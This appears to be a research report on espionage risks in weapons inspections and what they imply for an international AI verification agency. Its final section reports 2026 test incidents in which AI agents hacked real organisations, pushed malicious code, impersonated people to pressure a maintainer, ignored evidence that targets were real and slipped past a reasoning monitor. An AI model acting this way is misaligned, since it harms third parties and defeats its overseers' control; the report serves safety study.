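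US officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were so high and discovery seemed so unlikely. They also wanted a source of their own, in case the UN body stopped operating as it had.

Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat earlier categorical denials. A White House spokesman acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. The story is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than in the Hague case, where the Dutch seized equipment.

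The disclosures came too late to have ended the inspections. Iraq barred inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, UNSCOM left just before the bombing in December, and the first newspaper reports appeared in January 1999. But Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying well before that, and had barred UNSCOM's American employees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq weapons inspections 1991-1998*. The disclosures supported that accusation and made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. By March, Russia was calling for UNSCOM to be abolished, Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

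The same month, a UN panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly where it could and limit its use of staff whom governments lent for free (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). It also said that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should get none back. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and demanded that Iraq give it unrestricted access (United Nations, 1999). UNMOVIC's inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left.

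It is hard to keep information flowing only from intelligence agencies to inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites. Amorim's panel accepted that inspectors might have to talk to the agencies to clarify information they had received, and an inspector's questions can reveal what the inspectors have found. An AI inspection agency would face the same problem if it depended on American or Chinese intelligence to find undeclared data centres.

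### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iran and the IAEA accused each other. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that the IAEA told its members on 31 May it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said this dated back several years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Iran called the claim slanderous and unsubstantiated, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*.

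The day after Grossi's remarks, an Iranian news agency reported a more serious accusation, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. It cited an intelligence source who said the IAEA had passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence, along with the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran then published a first batch of documents, which allegedly included records of Grossi's meetings with Israel's former representative to the agency and her request for an urgent meeting in May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025).

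A director of the IAEA routinely meets ambassadors, so these records would not show that he gave away secrets. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents. The Jerusalem Post said some were public records of Grossi's visits, and Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described one as a planning memo for a university panel. All three outlets are Israeli and hardly neutral, but readers could check their descriptions against the documents. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reported that Iran's intelligence minister later made a different charge from collusion, that Israel had spied on the IAEA itself.

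Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, a day after the first documents appeared, and the United States bombed them later that month. Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the Supreme National Security Council to approve any cooperation with the IAEA, according to Trend. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported that Iran also barred Grossi, and that a parliamentary adviser repeated the charge about the scientists' names and called the inspectors spies.

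The bombing probably did more than the documents to shut the inspectors out, but the spying charge gave Iran a public reason to refuse them. Before the American strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to bomb grade. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* reported that by mid-2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify this stock for nearly a year. In June, Iran said it had no plans for inspections of the damaged sites, according to Dawn's *Iran says IAEA inspections of damaged nuclear sites are not planned* (2026).

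Such an accusation is easy to make and very hard to disprove, especially since UNSCOM's history makes it believable. An AI agency could rebut one somewhat better than the IAEA can if its models ran only in a sealed facility that recorded everything leaving it. The record could show that no file went to a rival state, but not what an inspector had memorised.

### Which inspectors may see a weapon design

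Inspectors can also spread a weapon by learning how to build it. Amorim's panel recorded that Iraq's secret programme had reached design and experimental work on a nuclear weapon, and its design documents would have helped any other state that wanted one. Inspectors from nuclear-armed states handled those documents because their governments already knew how to build a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave those governments a legal reason for caution. In Article I, the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise not to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. The article does not bind the IAEA, so it does not directly forbid the agency to show a drawing to an inspector from Brazil. But if an American expert on loan to the agency had explained the drawing to that inspector, the United States might have been in breach.

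Restricting secret documents to the nuclear powers conflicts with the remedy for spying. UNSCOM suffered because it relied too heavily on experts from a few powerful states, and Amorim's panel wanted staff from a broad range of countries. The restriction increases reliance on those same few states. If only American and Chinese inspectors could examine a frontier model's weights, the two governments best able to exploit what they learned would be the only ones with access, and other members would have to trust their findings.

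The nuclear rule also works poorly for a model's dangerous knowledge. Inspectors testing whether a model can guide someone through making a biological weapon have to read its answers, and a correct answer is a set of instructions. The treaty banning biological weapons allows no state to have them, so there is no obvious nationality from which to choose the inspectors. It would be safer to let very few people read the answers and to store as few as possible.

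In August 2007, staff closing UNMOVIC's office in Manhattan found vials that inspectors had brought back from Iraq years earlier and lost track of. An inventory suggested that the vials might hold phosgene, a poison gas that armies used in the First World War, but tests later showed that they held a harmless solvent. Copies of a model are easier to make than vials and much easier to forget, so a verification agency would need to count its copies as carefully as the IAEA counts plutonium.

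### The operations nobody hears about

These cases became public because something went wrong for the spies or someone talked. The Dutch caught the GRU team with its equipment running, and Parastoo announced its own theft. Officials told reporters about ElBaradei's calls and the antennas in Iraq. A careful operation with loyal staff would not become public in these ways.

The operation in Iraq stayed secret even after several people outside it had noticed signs of it. Some of UNSCOM's technicians detected strange bursts of radio traffic when American spy planes passed overhead, but could not identify the source. According to Gellman, an Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed the transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the US National Security Agency about it in May 1997, apparently without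 getting an explanation. The public learned of the operation almost two years later.

The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often agencies are spied on. If outsiders learned of one operation in five, four known cases would mean about 20 in all, but nobody knows the real fraction. When asked about the ElBaradei reports in 2004, the IAEA's spokesman said, "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on," according to The Week's *U.S. spied on IAEA*.

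Publicity also makes inspection agencies seem to work for spies more often than they do, so counting accusations would be misleading. A government under investigation has a motive to accuse its inspectors, and Iran's accusation received wide coverage despite a lack of good evidence. Spies still target agencies more often than the proven cases show.

### What a stolen model changes

Baker compares nuclear inspections with possible inspections of AI chips and is fairly optimistic that secrets can be protected. States accepted serious risks in the nuclear case. Nearly all agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that, with enough work on methods that protect private data, AI chip users would have no more to worry about than states did then.

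That argument applies best to an agency that inspects data centres and holds no models. Someone who steals an inspection report learns something about a factory or a missile base, but still has to act on it. Even a stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take years to produce. But a thief can use a stolen model as soon as it is loaded onto suitable chips. If one copy needs 16 chips, a thief with 1,600 can run 100 copies at once, each on a different task.

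Inspectors would therefore have less time to recover from a theft. The Netherlands waited almost six months to expose the GRU team, and the Security Council took most of 1999 to replace UNSCOM. Such delays are tolerable when the loss is a login the owner can cancel or a reputation a new organisation can rebuild. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours or minutes, though he is not certain.

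The lesson from UNSCOM's camera relays applies more directly. UNSCOM could not build the system it needed, so it accepted one from a member state and let that state's technicians maintain it. An AI agency would probably have to do the same with its chips, its sealed facilities and perhaps its analysis model, because very few countries can make any of them. Brundage thinks such an agency would need a highly international staff and a reputation for neutrality. But UNSCOM's chairmen were a Swede and an Australian, and their nationalities did not help them discover what was inside the relays. The agency would need its own engineers, from several countries, who could take borrowed equipment apart.

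## How could one state's secrets reach another through the agency's model?

Inspectors who check whether a state is complying with an agreement also learn unrelated things about the state. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. The access that proves a state is complying can also show a rival where the state is weak. If the rival could gain too much from that knowledge, the two states won't agree to limits, even when both would be better off with them.

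An AI agency would face the same problem, and its model could make the problem worse by analyzing the records of one rival after another.

### Why some agreements cannot be inspected

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches it and can respond by attacking or arming itself. Inspections must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

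The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the model's discount for future benefits, the first state will not cheat in secret if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the other state withdraws when it discovers the cheating. G is how much better off the cheater is if it arms successfully than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

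Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, and the expected loss, (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10, reaches 5 when τ is about 44 per cent. If inspections could reach a detection probability of 70 per cent before they exposed too much, any level between 44 and 70 per cent would work. But if the same inspections also exposed the state's air defences, the maximum might be 30 per cent, and no amount of inspection would satisfy both sides.

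In the model, if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, states can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they can add inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile. The conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, since inspectors then have to look closely. It is also worse when the state keeps other secrets in the same place.

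Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed UNSCOM's most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

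Other scholars think domestic politics blocks more agreements than spying does. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the other side refuses inspections that would reassure them. The two explanations are hard to separate. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that both numbers were political judgements, and that the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

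### A data centre with mixed work

Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, applies this argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. A data centre is big, fixed and uses a lot of power, so in some ways it is as easy to watch as a missile silo. But it is hard to tell from the outside what the computers inside are doing. Daley compares the data centre to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He takes the example from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

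The same chips may serve permitted research, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking whether someone has trained a forbidden model might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work the chips do. This information could also show how quickly the state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support its military.

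Suppose State A has a centre with 100,000 AI chips. Commercial customers use 60,000, declared AI research uses 20,000 and the military uses 20,000. State A wants to exempt the military chips from inspection. But 20,000 chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year, enough for 24 of the secret runs described earlier, which each used 5,000 chips for 60 days. An exemption would therefore give a cheating government a place to hide such runs. Putting military and civilian work in one building makes closer inspection necessary, but also more dangerous for State A.

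State A could move the military work to a separate building, which would protect the rest of the centre from this problem. The other parties would still want some assurance about the new building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, but would still require proof that no dangerous AI work was done there.

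### An inspection in State A, then one in State B

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have both joined the agreement. In March the agency inspects A's data centre using an analysis model, and in June it inspects a similar centre in B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts any unauthorised access as a leak, whether or not the information becomes public. By that definition, A's secrets could leak to B at several points.

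Secrets could first leak when the inspectors ask the model a question. If the agency has query access to a model hosted by a company in State B, the inspectors must send State A's job records to that company along with their questions. B's government could then order the company to hand everything over. Even without records attached, forty questions about one group of chips would show B what the agency suspected. If the host were in State A, A could learn what the inspectors had noticed and prepare an explanation. The agency can avoid both problems by running the model on its own machines.

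Any file the model reads might also contain text that it treats as an instruction. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that researchers have shown how a crafted email or web page could make a vulnerable AI assistant leak sensitive information.

By April the agency has a store of questions, answers and copied records. It keeps them because A might dispute the findings and an auditor might want to see how the inspectors reached them. But someone working for B could copy the store in May. Ordinary chatbot records have already been exposed in large numbers. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable, and data brokers reportedly sold transcripts that included patient information healthcare workers had entered.

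Transcripts of the inspectors' conversations with the model would probably be more useful to a spy than the original records, especially if the spy had little time. A year of job schedules is long and mostly routine, but the model's answers would pick out the unusual parts and explain them.

The agency might also train the model a little on A's records so that it learns what normal activity looks like. This changes the model's weights, and the model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training material. In June the agency brings the model to State B, whose technicians insist on testing any equipment that enters their building. They type the beginning of a typical job label and let the model complete it. If the model supplies the name of one of A's military projects, B has learned that name without breaking into any system.

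If a model only reads state A's records during an inspection, its weights do not change, so it does not store the records there. However, the surrounding software may save secrets from those records, for example in notes that the model writes for later use. An agency that never tunes its model could therefore still carry state A's secrets to state B if it forgets to delete those notes.

Finally, one of the engineers on the March inspection is a citizen of State B. When her contract ends in December, she returns to a job in B's defence ministry. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, notes that a host can choose where inspectors go and confiscate their notes, but nobody can show what they remember. Vaynman adds that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

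An engineer who spent a week reading raw job records would forget most of them, but she could easily remember the analysis model's one-page explanation of how A's military uses the centre. State A could refuse inspectors from B, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets both the inspected state and the state that asked for a special inspection approve the team. Refusing B's inspectors protects A's secrets, but B must then rely on other people's word about its main rival.

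### Why a better analyst is a better spy

State B could also learn A's secrets from records that don't contain them. Suppose A withholds everything about its military work and gives inspectors only the centre's total power use and the schedule of civilian jobs. Each busy chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and idle chips use nothing. On an ordinary day, all 80,000 civilian chips are busy and use 112 megawatts, but the meter shows 123.2. The other 11.2 megawatts must be going to 8,000 busy military chips.

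On some days the meter reads 140 megawatts, so all 20,000 military chips are busy. If this happens for three days before every naval exercise, anyone who sees the readings can tell that the navy plans its exercises at this centre. In a crisis, a sudden rise in power use might warn B that A is preparing an operation. No single reading is secret, and A may not realise what the readings show together.

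A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley calls this collateral inference and argues that the methods for detecting a forbidden training run can also be used for it.

The power readings show why the two abilities would be so hard to separate. To rule out a secret training run, the model has to determine what the military chips are doing. A large training run would use steady power for weeks, while planning for exercises would produce short bursts. A weak model could establish only that 8,000 chips were unaccounted for, but a stronger one could show that the pattern fitted naval planning and did not fit training. That finding would clear A of cheating but also expose its secret. The agency can restrict what the model reports, but the model still needs the ability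 to infer what the chips are being used for.

A more capable model can also compare more records. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need about four working years, but many copies of a model could compare them all quickly. State A's officials might approve every document individually without knowing what a model could learn from the whole set. Vaynman similarly argues that a state used to have a good sense of what it had to hide, but AI makes it less clear which details are dangerous to reveal.

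This risk grows over time. If the agency keeps State A's power readings until 2030, a model built that year may find things in them that no model could find in 2026. State A therefore has to consider what future models might infer, and Daley expects it to assume the worst.

He thinks this could set off a feedback loop. A state that fears collateral inference restricts the data it provides. Inspectors then know less about its compliance, and politicians who oppose the agreement use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. Better analysis may recover some of the missing information, but it also gives the state more reason to hold data back, so a stronger monitoring tool could make an agreement harder to reach.

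This argument is plausible, but Daley bases it on nuclear history and how the technology works, and no AI inspections exist yet to test it. Better analysis can also reduce the need for access. If satellite pictures and public records already show that a data centre is idle, inspectors have less reason to ask for its power readings. Vaynman accepts that AI improves monitoring from outside a state's borders but concludes that, overall, it makes agreements less likely. Her pessimism in 2021 came partly from image-recognition systems that failed in strange ways, and today's models are much more capable. But her main worry, that a state cannot demonstrate what its AI has learned from the data, applies at least as strongly to these newer models.

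B may have frontier models of its own, and if it also gets A's power readings, it can analyse them itself. Giving the agency a weaker model would not protect A in that case. The agency's model adds most to the danger when A's data stays secure but the model's conclusions reach people from B. If A has to choose, it should care more about where its data goes than about how capable the agency's model is.

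Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He wants a technical body to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine sources. He admits that some leakage is unavoidable, and that nobody yet knows whether such a system would work against a state.

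### An agency that passes everything on

By contrast, one part of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. They state explicitly that the body does not filter or withhold anything from the two countries.

The draft relies heavily on national intelligence agencies, mostly for political reasons. An agreement needs both the United States and China because they lead in AI, and Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on judging compliance from its own analysis. Separate efforts would also let both countries keep as much independence as possible and provide a backup if the technical body missed something. Building an equally capable intelligence service inside an international body would also be unprecedented.

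Under the rule, Washington and Beijing would each know that the other had received the same files, so neither could suspect the agency of secretly favouring its rival.

But if A is the United States and B is China, the agreement requires the agency to give A's information to B, so no leak is needed. Any other member's records would go to both. A German or Brazilian data centre would have to reveal its work to both governments, while Germany and Brazil would have no right to see American or Chinese records in return.

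Other parts of the draft protect secrets, and it is not clear how they fit with the rule against filtering. Inspectors may not take storage devices from a training site. On special inspections, they may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and the technical body must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. It may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. These duties make sense if inspectors remove sensitive material before the technical body receives it, since the body has little discretion under the rule after that.

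The conflict is sharpest for model weights. The draft lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. Read literally, the sharing rule could require the body to give an American company's model to China. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they leave the details of monitoring to a later annex and ask for protections against copying. They also list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal, but argue that the danger from superintelligent AI is much worse. A negotiator who agreed might still want the annex to explicitly exempt weights from the sharing rule.

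### What could stop the leaks

An agency could combine several protections. Some are ready to use, while others still need years of work.

| Protection | What it helps to prevent | What can still leak | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh model for each inspection | A tuned model reproducing old records | Stored transcripts and staff memories | Ready now |
| Verified erasure | Later use of stored records | Copies made before the erasure | Destroying disks is ready; electronic proof is in development |
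| Information barrier | Inspectors reading the secret material | Facts pieced together from repeated answers | Built for nuclear material; research for AI records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Exposure of the data behind a claim | Whatever the claim itself reveals | Established in theory; research for frontier AI |
| Confidential testing on site | Records leaving the building | Approved results and staff memories | Basic versions are close; protection against states is research |

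The simplest protection is to reload the model's original weights for every inspection and discard everything the previous inspection produced. This is inexpensive and needs no new technology. However, the model would not learn from earlier inspections, and a model tuned on ten data centres might detect something odd in the eleventh. The agency could recover part of this benefit by tuning the model on invented records, or on general lessons that the inspected states had approved.

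State A would also want proof that its records were gone. Deleting the files would be weak proof, since the agency might have another copy. The inspectors could remove the disks and destroy them in front of A's technicians, or leave the whole machine behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 advanced AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so leaving behind a machine with that many chips at each of 20 inspections a year would cost the agency about $10 million annually. The agency would have to use an open-weight model or remove the weights first to avoid giving A a frontier model.

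A cheaper method is to fill the machine's memory with random data supplied by A, then ask for it back. If the machine returns all of it, there was no room left for the old records. The test does not work if the machine has memory that A does not know about, or if someone copied the records out beforehand. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some inspection schemes need. It says it is working on memory wipes but does not report any results.

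#### The nuclear information barrier

The best precedent for an information barrier is the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996. The two governments were considering placing plutonium from dismantled warheads under IAEA inspection. Inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but a full measurement could reveal the warhead's design.

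The engineers put the radiation detector and a computer inside a closed system. The computer checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Inspectors saw only red or green lights. The owner had to be sure that the equipment did not record secret measurements, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show green every time. The partners built and demonstrated prototypes, but the two countries had not placed any warhead material under the system when the initiative ended in 2002.

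With a similar barrier in A's data centre, the analysis model would run on a sealed machine, read all the records and report only whether it had found an unexplained training run. This would stop inspectors from learning about naval exercises. But inspectors may have new questions about a data centre every day, whereas they have only a few fixed questions about a warhead container. If the model reports an unexplained run, they will want to know which chips ran it and when.

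Inspectors could work out a secret number even if the model gave only yes-or-no answers. Suppose they ask whether the military used more than 50,000 chips on a given day and, if the answer is no, whether it used more than 25,000. Each answer halves the range, so 17 questions are enough to find the exact number in a centre with 100,000 chips. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often inspectors could ask them. They would also have to check the model inside the barrier, which is much harder than checking a radiation detector because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers.

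#### Proofs and sealed tests

Cryptography could let State A prove a claim without showing its records to a model or a person. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* explains that the checker in a zero-knowledge proof learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. The check accepts a true claim from an honest prover with high probability and has only a small chance of accepting a false one. For example, A might prove that no job in its records used more than a million chip-hours without revealing any job's name or purpose.

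The proof shows only that the claim is true of the records A used. If A left a secret run out of those records, the proof would be mathematically correct even though the claim about the data centre was false, so inspectors would still need meters or network sensors that A could not control. Daley notes that even a well-designed proof cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

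The two sides could use the confidential computing described earlier for an inspected model, in a sealed system at the developer's site. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI expects minimal versions of secure evaluation to be available soon but, like the UN board, doubts that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by well-resourced states. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes adding network sensors and other equipment to existing data centres and controlling the movement of information, so that rivals would not need a chip they both trusted. It is a working paper that invites criticism from other researchers, so an agency could not simply order the system.

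Companies are building some of the parts. Amodo's pilot, on one rack of chips, combines network sensors with recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the work to check that it matches what the operator declared. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This should produce better evidence than a company's own claims. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, argues that research now could lower the cost and security risks of later agreements.

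Joint tests by rival governments would also help, but they can be slow. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

Until the sealed systems are ready, the agency could do the work in State A on a machine with no outside connection and take away only a short report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. State A could read the report before the inspectors left and object to any detail unrelated to compliance. It should not be able to delete details itself, because it could then delete evidence of cheating. A small panel agreed in advance could rule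 on any objection within a day or two.

The engineer from State B would still remember what she had seen. The agency could show the model's full answers to only two or three inspectors and ask them to promise to wait several years before working for a government again. But it could do little to enforce that promise once she was back in B, especially if B's government asked her to break it.

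## Can inspectors' own tests cause harm?

A test can do damage even when everyone involved is honest, because the model being tested may act on computers that have nothing to do with the inspection. This happened several times in 2026, in tests run by a government institute, developers and a contractor that developers had hired.

### Why testing is riskier than ordinary use

Unlike ordinary customers, evaluators often use a model with its safety filters off. To test a dangerous ability that takes many steps, they also run the model as an *agent*, with software that lets it issue commands and use other programs for hours without a person approving each step. They then give it a task that requires that ability. In a cyber test, the agent usually has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

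Hard tasks increase the danger. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says there is good reason to think near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that cyber tests favour persistence in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

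Many inspections would not need an agent. A model that answers a few hundred written questions about biology may produce a dangerous answer, but it cannot act on that answer without tools. The risk of accidents comes mainly from testing a model's ability to hack or to work unsupervised for long periods.

### The AI Security Institute's runs in July

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

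| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

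AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of a security alert on the morning of 28 July, and they stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had been going on since 25 July. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the alert came from general network monitoring.

AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models internet access and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. An international agency could easily make the same mistake. If it needed its member states' approval to change a test procedure, its rules might fall several model generations behind.

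### Tests that reached real organisations

A public warning came on 21 July, four days before AISI's first unsanctioned action, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. This happened during a developer's internal test, with no outside evaluator involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test.

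OpenAI might have caught the problem earlier. In a letter to Anthropic about that company's own incidents, US congressman Casar (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw unauthorised communication between the models in late May but nobody escalated it.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had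 noticed the intrusion.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

All four incidents took place in test environments built by one outside evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, says neither company knew about the access, and has approached the repairs as if it were responsible.

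Irregular found a similar case with OpenAI's models, which had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributed this to a configuration error at Irregular, The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reports. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular argued that such findings show the need for rigorous testing and promised a white paper. The accounts from Irregular's customers do not establish which company should have checked the connection.

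Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* counts a case involving Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weak testing environments.

Such accidents are rare per run, but an agency would make many runs. Anthropic's July figures were six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If an agency tested 50 models a year with 200 runs each under the same conditions, the chance that at least one of its 10,000 runs broke into a real system would be about 35 per cent. But four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company because of the same error, and counting them as one accident lowers the chance to about 19 per cent. At AISI's July rate, an agency could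 expect an accident within its first week.

### How much better configuration would fix

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models were wrong about where they were, arguably with good reason. If that fully explains the incidents, evaluators can prevent a repeat by closing the connection and telling the model which systems it may attack.

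Evaluators and developers have since done much of this. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default and to check before every test that the environment is isolated. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution, give the model explicit limits, and monitor each run so that they can stop it if the model crosses those limits. AISI announced live monitoring and tighter network controls. It has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By October, internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

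But Anthropic had by then revised its explanation, reporting in September that its models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI's researchers found much the same when they recreated their own incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar but less prominent results in other developers' models. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays of the same incident, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

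AISI says that nobody had specifically told its agents to stay off the open internet, but a written instruction might not have been enough to stop them. The Insider reports that, according to OpenAI, both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions consisted of going online in ways the prompt had forbidden.

The new safeguards had mixed results when Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents it already knew about. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Catching known incidents in a developer's own test is also easier than catching the next unknown one. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for an independent investigation with METR, a nonprofit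 that evaluates frontier models.

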